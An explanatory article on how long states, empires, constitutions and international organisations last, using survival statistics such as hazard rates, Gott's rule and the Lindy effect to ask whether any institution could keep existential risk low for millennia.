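# How long states, constitutions and international agreements last, and whether any government could keep existential risk low for millennia

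## The question and the basic terms

The longevity of political institutions is how long states, constitutions, treaties and international organisations continue to exist and function. Political scientists study it to find out why governments fall. Planners of nuclear-waste sites have also had to consider it, because the waste stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. It also matters in the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Several writers in that debate expect humanity to reduce this risk and then keep it low for thousands of years or much longer. If a government or treaty keeps the risk low, that safety lasts only as long as the government or treaty does, unless something else takes over.

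### The time of perils hypothesis

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there, provided humanity survives the next few centuries. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies powerful enough to destroy them: some set limits on what they may do and pass through safely, and others perish. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, split the hypothesis into two claims. One is that the risk is higher today than at any earlier time in human history, which few people dispute. The other is that after a few centuries the risk will fall drastically and permanently, and this is the controversial part. (Jebari and Adler write about extinction only, which is narrower than existential risk.)

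It matters a lot whether existential risk is kept low permanently, because the risk accumulates over the centuries. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Jebari and Adler point out that if every later century carried the same risk, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) calculates how the value of reducing extinction risk today depends on the risk in later centuries. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. He then adds a time of perils, during which risk stays at 20% per century before dropping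 permanently to a lower level. If that period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life when the later risk is 0.1% per century, but only 1.6 centuries when it is 1%.

The same formula also covers a safe period that ends. Suppose an institution holds risk down to 0.1% per century but collapses after five centuries, and risk then returns permanently to 20% per century. The future beyond the dangerous period is then worth about nine centuries instead of about a thousand, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a little under a fifth of one century. So an institution that lasts five hundred years, which would be a long life for a government, provides only a small part of the value the hypothesis predicts.

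Thorstad grants that people might found international institutions to prevent existential catastrophe, and that these might last for several centuries. But in his simplest model, removing all risk for a given number of centuries adds only that many centuries' worth of value. To produce the astronomical value that some writers claim, the institutions would have to reduce risk in very distant centuries too, and he doubts that institutions founded today will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence".

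Jebari and Adler, who defend the hypothesis, concede that their proposed world system of governance may not support it if the system would probably unravel after a few centuries. They reply that several theorists of international relations expect such a system to be stable, for example because democracies seldom fight each other. This reply gives reasons to expect stability but lacks the evidence it most needs, which is a record of how long governments have lasted. Jebari and Adler do have a weaker claim to fall back on, that a world system would make the next centuries, and perhaps millennia, survivable and so give people time to find other protections. The system would then have to last only until those protections were in place.

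### What could hold the risk low

Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which "existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects the relevant passages of his book, gives his arithmetic. A steady risk of 1% per century would leave humanity only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90%. The post adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were low enough, since 1 in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1% over a trillion years. Ord lists lasting institutions among the ways to reach existential security, along with greater prudence and a better understanding of the risks. By his figures, an institution that only kept risk at 1% per century would not be enough.

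Technology, as well as institutions, might keep existential risk low. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry reprints seven reasons the researcher Carl Shulman has given to think that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries. Most of them involve technology: wealth and engineering that protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation against biological threats, local production that can regrow after a disruption, and colonies in space. Some of these would need little from any government, though somebody would have to maintain the detectors and barriers. Shulman's last reason does involve an institution. He imagines AI police systems enforcing treaties against wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

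Space settlement, perhaps the best known of these alternatives, would help most against natural hazards such as asteroids. Thorstad objects in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that natural hazards are a tiny part of the problem by the pessimists' own estimates. Ord puts the risk from them at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. The rest comes from what people do, especially with new technology. Laws, treaties and governments are the usual means of restraining what people do, so they remain a serious candidate for keeping the risk low, despite their reputation for not lasting.

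### Five kinds of institution and how they end

A *state* is an organisation that controls a territory and the people who live in it. It ends when another state absorbs it, when it merges with a neighbour or when it breaks up. Some researchers also count a state as ended when it loses control of its territory. Lemke, in *How States Die*, holds that a state exists wherever state-like bodies control a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise them, and he counts Somalia as a state that died in 1991. Somalia kept its name and its membership of the United Nations, so a researcher who counted only absorption, merger and break-up would record no death there. Researchers have had little time to settle such matters. In 2004, Fazal wrote in *State Death in the International System* that scholars of international relations had never systematically examined the rate or the causes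 of state death.

A *political regime* is the set of formal and informal rules by which a country chooses its leaders. It ends when those rules change in some essential way, for instance in a coup or when an elected president abolishes elections. A change of government under the same rules does not end the regime.

For measuring lifetimes, a *constitution* is the written document or set of documents that stands above ordinary law and sets out the main offices of the state and their powers. It ends when a new constitution replaces it or when rulers set it aside. Amendment doesn't end it, although a large enough amendment may leave little of the original. A state can continue after its constitution ends. In 1958, the French adopted a new constitution and began to choose their leaders under different rules, but the French state continued.

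An *international organisation* is a formal body that states set up among themselves; *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* puts the minimum at three states. It ends when its members dissolve it or merge it into another body, but not when just one member leaves.

A *treaty regime* is a treaty together with the meetings, inspections and habits of compliance that develop around it. It ends when the treaty expires, when the parties terminate it, or when so many parties withdraw that it no longer binds the states it was meant to restrain. A regime with only two parties ends when either one withdraws.

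### Formal and functional survival

Most of these endings have a date in the public record, so they are easy to count, but they are less reliable evidence of whether anyone is still doing the institution's job. *Formal survival* means that an institution still exists legally or in name. *Functional survival* means that the institution or a successor still performs its task.

The League of Nations shows how long an institution can formally exist after it has stopped serving its purpose. The victors of the First World War founded it in 1920 to keep the peace, and at its height it had 58 members. Japan, Germany and Italy left in the 1930s, and the Second World War began in 1939. The League still existed in law throughout the war, until its 23 remaining members dissolved it in April 1946. A data set of formal lifetimes would list it as lasting 26 years, but it served as a means of preventing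 war between great powers for at most 19, and many historians would say fewer.

The League also had a successor, the United Nations, which began in October 1945. The two organisations formally overlapped, but the League had stopped doing its job at least six years before the United Nations took it over. A *succession gap* is the time between when one institution stops doing a job and when another starts doing it. Such gaps matter more for existential risk than for most purposes of government, because humanity could not recover from even one existential catastrophe. A chain of successors could in principle protect humanity as well as a single long-lived institution, but only if the gaps were short or no such catastrophe happened during them.

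*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, treats the survival of values as much more important than the survival of any particular regime. It also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work that humans can do) could make some institutions last indefinitely. Values can outlive the body that first adopted them, but somebody has to act on them to keep risk low, so functional survival is still what researchers should measure where the evidence allows it. Often the records contain only formal lifetimes, so researchers count those instead.

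### Hazard rates and survival curves

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an institution ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. The *survival curve* is the share of institutions still in existence at each age; it starts at 100% and can only go down. Either one can be worked out from the other. To last *T* years an institution has to get through each year in turn, so its chance of doing so is

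S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T),

where h₁ is the hazard in its first year, h₂ in its second, and so on. If the hazard is the same number *h* every year, this shortens to S(T) = (1 − h)^T. Setting S(T) to 0.9 and solving for *h* gives the annual hazard that allows a 90% chance of lasting the whole period, h = 1 − 0.9^(1/T).

| Period | Annual hazard for a 90% chance of lasting | Annual hazard for a 50% chance of lasting |
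|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 1 in 950 | about 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 years | about 1 in 9,500 | about 1 in 1,440 |
| 10,000 years | about 1 in 95,000 | about 1 in 14,400 |

These hazards are very low. An institution that meets the standard for a century, with a hazard of 1 in 950 every year, has about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. With a constant hazard *h*, the mean lifetime is 1/*h*, so a 90% chance of reaching a thousand years requires a type of institution that lasts 9,500 years on average, whereas premodern empires lasted something like two centuries.

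The hazard need not be constant. It might fall as an institution gains loyalty and experience, or rise as it decays. The table is still a fair guide in those cases if one reads its figures as averages over the whole period, because the chance of survival depends on the total of the yearly hazards. For a 90% chance, that total can be no more than about 0.105, whether the period is a century or ten millennia. A single decade with a 1% hazard each year would add 0.1 to the total, which is nearly all of that limit.

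Estimating a hazard rate requires knowing how long each institution has existed, as well as how many have ended. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, which contradicts the common assumption that such bodies hardly ever disappear. That share isn't a hazard rate, because some of the organisations had two centuries in which to die and others had only a few years. It is also unknown how long the surviving ones will last. Statisticians call this kind of incomplete data *censoring*, and a study that ignored it by averaging only completed lifetimes would usually make institutions look shorter-lived than they are.

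### Lasting and protecting

Whether an institution lasts is a separate question from whether existential risk stays low while it lasts, and a government could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a world government might have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, with existential risk at 1% per century while it lasts. Humanity's chance of getting through ten such centuries is about 90%, so the chance that the government lasts and no existential catastrophe happens is about 81%. If the risk were 10% per century, that figure would drop to about 31%, even though the government would be just as likely to last.

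A lasting institution might also be the catastrophe itself. Ord's definition of existential risk covers an unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, so a tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count as a failure. And a good institution might end without harm if technology had already made its work unnecessary.

The evidence on how long institutions last comes mainly from statistical studies of empires, modern states, regimes, constitutions and international organisations. It also comes from histories of arms-control agreements and a few very old institutions, and from plans for guarding nuclear waste over ten thousand years. The evidence on whether a lasting government would keep existential risk low is mostly argument, because no world government has ever existed.

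## What an institution's age says about how much longer it will last

How much longer a government of a given age is likely to last depends on how the hazard rate of similar governments, their chance of ending in a given year if they have survived until then, changes as they get older. If the rate rises, a government that has lasted 200 years may be worn out and near its end. If the rate falls, it may be so well established that it will last for centuries more. If the rate stays the same, its age is no guide to how much longer it will last.

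### Constant, rising and falling hazard

If the hazard changes smoothly and not in yearly steps, the chance of surviving to age *t* is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from the founding to age *t*. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses this relation to work out when old things should be expected to outlast young ones.

The simplest case is a constant hazard *k*, which gives the exponential distribution S(t) = e^(−kt). This distribution is memoryless. If *k* is 1 in 200 per year, a new institution has an expected lifetime of 200 years, and one that is already 200 years old has an expected 200 years left. Radioactive atoms decay this way. A state's survival might follow the same pattern if its only danger were randomly timed invasions by stronger neighbours.

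If an institution decays from within, its hazard rises. Statisticians often describe ageing with a Weibull curve:

h(t) = (s/L)(t/L)^(s−1), S(t) = e^(−(t/L)^s).

Here *L* sets the time scale and *s* the shape. The hazard is constant if *s* is 1, rises with age if *s* is above 1 and falls with age if *s* is below 1. With *s* = 2, the hazard is proportional to age, and an *L* of 226 years gives an average lifetime of 200 years, as in the constant case. But an institution that has reached 200 will last, on average, only another 92 years.

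The Lindy effect is the opposite pattern, in which expected remaining life grows with age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about how long comedians' careers would last, which involved the regulars at Lindy's delicatessen. A power law is the usual way to write it:

h(t) = c/t, S(t) = (m/t)^c,

for ages above some minimum *m*. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, shows that expected further life is then the present age divided by *c* − 1, as long as *c* is above 1. With *c* = 2, a 200-year-old institution can expect another 200 years, and if it gets to 400 it can expect another 400. The result is sensitive to *c*: the same 200-year-old institution can expect 400 more years if *c* is 1.5, but only 100 if *c* is 3.

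| Shape of hazard | Annual hazard at age 200 | Expected further years at age 50 | At age 200 | At age 800 | Chance that a 200-year-old lasts another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1/200) | 0.5% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.7% |
| Rising (Weibull, *s* = 2, *L* = 226) | 0.8% | 158 | 92 | 31 | about 1 in a trillion |
| Falling (power law, *c* = 2) | 1.0% | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2.8% |

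At age 200 the constant hazard and the power law give the same expected further life, but the median further life is 139 years under the constant hazard and only 83 under the power law. A few extremely long-lived institutions raise the power law's average, so it is a poor guide to how long any one institution will probably last. Even under the power law, the more favourable of the two for very long survival, a 200-year-old institution has only about a 1 in 2,600 chance of lasting another ten thousand years.

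### How the hazard can fall when no institution gets safer

Ord distinguishes a broad version of the Lindy effect, in which expected further life increases with age, from narrow versions, in which it equals the present age. Any steadily falling hazard produces the broad version. The narrow versions require a power law, with *c* = 2 if the mean further life equals the age and *c* = 1 if the median does.

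The essayist Nassim Taleb explains the effect as ageing in reverse, where shocks make a thing more robust. A government might become more robust by learning from each crisis. But a group's average risk of failure can also fall with age because its weakest members fail early, even if the rest don't change.

Imagine 1,000 governments founded on the same day. Half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 2% a year, and half are robust, with a constant hazard of 0.2% a year.

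| Age in years | Fragile governments left | Robust governments left | Average annual hazard of survivors | Average expected further life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.10% | 275 years |
| 100 | 66 | 409 | 0.45% | 437 years |
| 200 | 9 | 335 | 0.25% | 489 years |
| 300 | 1 | 274 | 0.21% | 498 years |

The average hazard among the surviving governments falls by more than four-fifths in three centuries because most of the fragile ones have ended, even though no government has grown stronger. A historian who could not tell the two kinds apart might wrongly conclude that governments grow stronger with age.

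If governments learn as they age, a new one may become less likely to fail the longer it survives. If old governments are just the robust ones that remain, age won't improve a new one, although its survival will gradually show whether it is robust. Copying the old ones might help, but only if the founders copy whatever made them robust. Ord notes that lifetimes alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone would have to examine individual institutions closely or run repeated trials on one of them, and there are few repeated trials of a government in history.

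Ord generalises the two-type case to a hazard that is constant but unknown, with every value between zero and some maximum *K* equally likely. Averaging over those values gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

which at high ages is close to 1/(Kt), a power law with *c* = 1. The Lindy effect appears even if every member's hazard rises with age, so long as the rise follows a power of age and the members differ enough in scale. It disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life.

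He adds that some of the possible hazards must be arbitrarily close to zero for this effect to last. If every hazard is above some fixed floor, the effect fades and the survival curve eventually becomes exponential. In the example above, the floor is 0.2% per year, so expected further life levels off at 500 years, even for a government that has already lasted two thousand. Real governments may well have such a floor, because some dangers, such as a war between great powers, threaten strong and weak ones alike. If these shared dangers added up to 1 in 1,000 per year, no government, whatever its age, would have more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another ten thousand years.

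### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its present age alone. He thought of it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. In that case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), where he used it to estimate how long the human species would last.

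The derivation is short. Let T be the total duration of something, t_p its present age and t_f its remaining life. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any moment in T, the chance that t_p is at most a fraction X of T is just X. Whenever that is true, t_f is at least (1/X − 1) times t_p. Writing Y for 1/X − 1 gives

P(t_f ≥ Y × t_p) = 1/(1 + Y).

Under this rule, an institution has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For a 200-year-old institution, that is between about five and 7,800 years. Its chance of lasting another thousand years is about 17%, and its chance of lasting another ten thousand is about 2%. For the United Nations, which is 81 years old, the corresponding chances are about 7.5% and 0.8%. The rule is a power law with *c* = 1, for which the mean remaining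 life is infinite.

The physicist Carlton Caves considers these chances of very long life much too high. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) uses the example of the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old when it published Gott's paper. Gott's rule gave it a 1 in 5 chance of publishing for more than another 492 years and a 1 in 20 chance of more than 2,337. Caves compares this with a constant hazard of 1 in 60 per year, on the grounds that an established journal's fortunes might change over roughly a human lifetime. The chance of another 123 years then falls from 50% to 13%, and the chance of another 492 falls to about 1 in 3,600. He also tries a hazard that falls with age, to allow for past success making future success more likely, but keeps the 60-year time scale. The chances of another 123 and 492 years are then 31% and 3%.

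Caves argues that political institutions have time scales of this sort too, because their managers and the public's loyalties change every generation or so. He also rejects the derivation itself. Someone who finds a thing in progress without knowing its age may be at any point in its life. If they then learn that it is 123 years old, they learn only that it did not end sooner. What they should expect of its future depends on what they already knew about how long such things last. In a second paper also titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepts Gott's rule for things with no identifiable time scale but says that most human institutions have one.

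To make the point, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that a fair test would use all 24. He also reports a larger test on the 313 world leaders in power in May 1993. The 95% range was right in 295 (94.6%) of the 312 cases decided by 2003. But the range is extremely wide. For a leader who had been in office for five years, it would be wrong only if the leader left within seven weeks or stayed for more than another 195 years. The test therefore has very little bearing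 on Caves's main complaint, which concerns the chances of very long futures.

Gott accepts that records of similar cases can improve on his rule. In May 1993 his rule predicted that President Clinton would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days, and he stayed for 2,795. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitution's term limits and the chances of re-election, death and removal narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796.

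Ord's paper explains how Gott's rule can pass so many tests and still make bad predictions. If someone guessed once a year that each person's remaining life would equal their current age, exactly half of the guesses would be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifetimes. But many of the guesses would be wildly wrong, such as giving a baby a few months and a 90-year-old another 90 years. Gott's rule is a reasonable starting point when age is the only thing known. For governments, there are also records of how long others lasted, and those should count for more.

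### Counting institutions that have not ended

Those records are censored, because many of the institutions in them still exist. Suppose that three of five governments ended at ages 40, 60 and 100, and the other two still exist at ages 150 and 250. Averaging the three completed lifetimes gives 67 years, but leaves out the two governments that have lasted longest. Counting the survivors as if they had ended today gives 120 years, which is still too low. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of endings divided by the total number of years that all five governments have existed. That is 3 in 600, or 1 in 200 per year, which implies a mean lifetime of 200 years.

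If the hazard may change with age, researchers make a similar calculation separately for each age. For example, they take the institutions that reached age 50 and find the share that ended before 51. An institution that still exists counts at every age it has reached and then drops out of the calculation. Researchers then multiply the chances of surviving each year to get the survival curve. This is called the Kaplan–Meier method. It works only if the institutions that drop out are as likely to fail as others of the same age. It can't estimate survival beyond the age of the oldest institution in the data, and the last part of the curve is usually based on very few cases.

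Starting from a list of institutions that exist today causes the opposite error. An institution that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist at any given moment, so the list will contain too many durable ones. Caves derives this bias in his first paper. If founders kept creating equal numbers of the fragile and robust governments described earlier, there would eventually be ten robust ones for every fragile one. Someone who looked only at the surviving governments would badly overestimate a new government's chances of lasting. A good data set therefore includes every institution founded in some period, even those that failed early and left little trace.

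### How much evidence a very low hazard would need

Even a complete record with no endings can only put an upper limit on the annual hazard. Suppose researchers observe N institution-years (one institution existing for one year is one institution-year) and see no endings. If the true annual hazard were *h*, the chance of such a record would be (1 − h)^N, or roughly e^(−hN). This falls to 5% when hN is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on the hazard is about 3/N.

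Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. If none of 100 patients dies, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the approximation as very accurate for large samples of independent trials.

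A 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years requires an average hazard of about 1 in 95,000 per year. To show that the hazard is below this, researchers would need about 285,000 institution-years without a failure. All 193 members of the United Nations would have to survive for nearly 1,500 years to provide that much evidence. A single world government would have to last 285,000 years, longer than the 200,000 years Gott gives as the age of *Homo sapiens*. One failure would raise the requirement to about 450,000 institution-years. Showing a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years would still take 28,500 institution-years without a failure.

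Real institution-years also provide less evidence than this calculation assumes, because they are not independent. One world war can end many states at once, so 200 states surviving a peaceful century is much weaker evidence than 20,000 independent one-year trials would be. States that never faced nuclear weapons or engineered diseases may also be a poor guide to how states will cope with them.

Engineers face the same difficulty with software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft control programs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli find that proving its reliability statistically would take an impossibly large amount of testing. Engineers can at least run many copies of a program at once, which nobody can do with a world government.

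*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the 3/N limit is deliberately pessimistic rather than a best estimate, and that the pessimism compounds when several such limits are combined. Ord discusses a milder formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of failure as equally likely. After *n* years without a failure, it puts the chance of failure in the next year at 1/(n + 2). After a century, that is 1 in 102, compared with about 3 in 100 under the 3/N limit. But even Laplace's formula doesn't reach 1 in 95,000 until an institution has lasted about 95,000 years.

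So no track record available now, or for a very long time to come, could show that an institution has a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Anyone who claims such a chance needs some other reason to think that the institution's hazard will be extremely low, and that reason has to cover the dangers all institutions share. Extending a curve fitted to past lifetimes is not enough, because the result depends on the curve. A 200-year-old institution's chance of lasting another ten thousand years is 1 in 51 under a power law with *c* = 1, 1 in 2,600 with *c* = 2, and practically zero with a constant hazard of 1 in 200 per year. A few centuries of data may not be enough to choose between these curves, and Ord warns that estimates this far out depend on ages well beyond any in the data.

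It takes much less evidence to show that a type of institution falls short. If there were ten independent endings in 2,000 institution-years, the lower 95% limit on a constant hazard would be about 1 in 370 a year. That is about 250 times the highest rate consistent with a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

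## Statistical studies of premodern states and empires

Researchers have found that premodern states and empires lasted roughly two to three centuries on average. They disagree about whether a state's risk of ending in a given year (its hazard rate) changes with age. Some find that it stays constant, and others that it rises for about two centuries. The findings differ partly because researchers define a state and its end differently.

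### Studies that found no ageing

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using lifetimes from tables that the political scientist Rein Taagepera published in the late 1970s. The mean lifetime is about 220 years. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's risk of ending was about 0.45% a year regardless of its age.

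According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, which reprints the list, Arbesman admits that more complicated curves fit the data more closely. The exponential's advantage is that it needs only one parameter. The article's own analysis of the list found a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between how late an empire appeared and how long it lasted, so later empires tended to be shorter-lived.

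Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using a database that economists had built to study trade within empires. The empires had a mean lifetime of 298 years, a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. These figures are close to those of an exponential distribution with the same mean, which would have a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298.

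Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed survival curve and the fitted one. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that if lifetimes were exponential, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 71% of the time. He calls this strong evidence for the exponential model, but adds in a footnote that a high p-value only shows a lack of significant evidence against it. Other curves could pass the same test. The test is also too lenient here, because he estimated the mean from the same data, which pulls the fitted curve towards them. A version that allows for this would give a lower p-value, though still well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

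The close match in standard deviation depends on two empires listed as lasting about 2,000 years. Without them, the standard deviation would be about 250 years and the mean 277. A hazard that rose slightly with age would tend to produce a standard deviation below the mean, but dropping the two longest lifetimes from any sample would also lower the standard deviation relative to the mean.

### Evidence that states age

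Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states*. In their data, the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then stabilised. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100 (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). Because a state's risk levels off, a few states can last much longer than usual.

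The researchers used two data sets. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they took 324 states, dating from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, from the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS). The other set was 291 polities from Seshat, a large databank of world history. Both showed the same pattern, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the compilers of MOROS took some entries from Seshat.

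MOROS is largely the work of Luke Kemp, a co-author of the paper who studies societal collapse. In an article that appeared in the Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, he and his colleagues report that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession. They also cite evidence of "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more slowly from shocks as it approaches a breaking point. Their examples are the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, which had crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE and recovered more slowly each time. Historians do not usually class either group as a state, so these cases show that societies can lose resilience but not that governments typically do.

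A rising hazard greatly reduces the chance of very long survival, even if it later levels off. For example, two groups of states could both last 200 years on average but face different hazards. In the first, the hazard is 0.5% a year throughout. In the second, it climbs steadily from zero to 0.89% a year over two centuries and then stays there. About 1 in 150 of the first group would reach a thousand years, but only about 1 in 3,000 of the second.

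### Missing short-lived states

Young states may look safe only because the records leave out many that failed early. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, notes that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left too little behind for archaeologists to find. Historians may also treat it as a revolutionary period rather than a state, as with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Researchers sampled most of the Seshat data at 100-year intervals, so a state that lasted 30 years had only a 30% chance of existing on a sampling date. A state that fell between dates would be missing unless someone deliberately added it.

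Wand built a model in which the hazard is constant, but the chance that a state enters the data starts at zero and grows with its lifetime. The number of recorded states with lifetime *t* is then proportional to

e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt)),

where *a* is the hazard and *b* sets how quickly the chance of being recorded approaches 100%. For MOROS, this model fits almost exactly as well as the rising hazard of Scheffer and colleagues. The two differ by about 1.1 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, and Wand considers that difference negligible. For Seshat, the rising hazard has a somewhat larger advantage. Wand says that he does not mean to refute the ageing result, only to show that missing data could produce much the same pattern.

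The list Arbesman used also has few short-lived empires. An exponential distribution with a mean of 220 years predicts that about eight of the 41 would have lasted less than 50 years, but only one did. Either explanation could account for this. If the cause is missing records, states lasted less time on average than all of these studies suggest.

Two other studies add to the disagreement. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* concludes that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE followed a Type I survivorship curve, in which most deaths come late in life, which implies that the hazard rises with age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties which found that their lifespans followed a power law, implying that the hazard falls with age.

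### What counts as one state

How long a state is recorded as lasting, and whether it is counted at all, can depend heavily on the researcher's judgement. Arbesman's list gives Elam, an ancient state in what is now south-western Iran, 1,000 years, while Ciliberti gives it about 2,000. Kemp left it out of MOROS, along with Venice, the Maya and 27 other polities, because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended.

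Rome and China cause a similar problem. Arbesman's list gives Rome 400 years and Byzantium 350. Ciliberti treats each as one unbroken polity that lasted just over a thousand years, but he counts every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. If he counted imperial China as one empire, it would have one of the longest lifetimes in his data, 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1912 CE, instead of many short ones. Chi Xu, a co-author of the ageing study, told Washington State University that the upper limit for Chinese dynasties was around 300 years.

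In MOROS, a state is a set of central institutions that extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. Kemp used the start and end dates that experts generally accept, but those experts did not share a definition of when a state starts or ends. The end of a state may be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

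The right choice depends on the question. Counting dynasties makes sense for studying how long a ruling family can keep power. But keeping a dangerous technology under guard depends on whether the guards keep working when the dynasty changes. The start and end dates in these data sets don't show that, so the studies measure formal survival much better than functional survival.

The results also depend on when a lifetime is taken to begin. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, used his own rules to define each empire's "adulthood date" and duration from changes in its area. Some of the resulting lifetimes differ greatly from those in history books. Arbesman's list, for example, gives the New Assyrian Empire 80 years, although historians usually date it from 911 to 609 BCE. Duration here seems to mean the time an empire spent as a large power, which would leave out its early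 growth. This may partly explain why Arbesman's mean is lower than Ciliberti's. Leaving out early growth would also make it hard for Arbesman to detect whether states are less likely to end in their first decades, whereas Scheffer and colleagues measured age from a state's formation.

Some of Taagepera's information is also out of date. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) gives the example of the Medes. In the 1970s, scholars thought the Medes ruled from central Turkey to central Iran or even Afghanistan. Historians can now be sure only that the Medes controlled part of the Zagros Mountains and could bully some of their neighbours. The Medes are not on Arbesman's list, but Kemp also used Taagepera's surveys to build MOROS.

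### Surviving a thousand or ten thousand years

If Ciliberti's exponential curve held at every age, the share of empires reaching a thousand years would be e^(−1000/298), or about 3.5%. About 3 in 10^15 would reach ten thousand years. With Arbesman's mean of 220 years, about 1.1% would reach a thousand years.

The ten-thousand-year figure is far less reliable than the thousand-year one. A sample of 168 lifetimes is too small to distinguish a constant hazard from one that rises or falls slightly with age. The table shows the results if the mean stays at 298 years but lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape *s* slightly below or above 1.

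| Hazard | Chance of reaching 1,000 years | Chance of reaching 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly falling (*s* = 0.9) | 4.5% | about 2 in 10^11 |
| Constant (*s* = 1) | 3.5% | about 3 in 10^15 |
| Slightly rising (*s* = 1.1) | 2.6% | about 1 in 10^20 |

The chance of lasting a thousand years changes by less than a factor of two, but the chance of lasting ten thousand years changes by a factor of more than a billion.

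The exponential fits the longest lifetimes in Ciliberti's data poorly. It predicts that about six of the 168 empires would last more than a thousand years, and he lists at least five. But it predicts only 0.2 empires lasting more than 2,000 years, and he lists two at around that age, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India. If the exponential were right, the chance of two or more would be about 2%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is least sensitive at the extremes, so this mismatch barely affects its result. Both lifetimes are doubtful, because Elam's dates are uncertain and the Pandyan kings were ruled by their neighbours for long periods. If they are roughly right, a few polities may have been much more durable than the rest, which would make very long survival more likely than the exponential implies.

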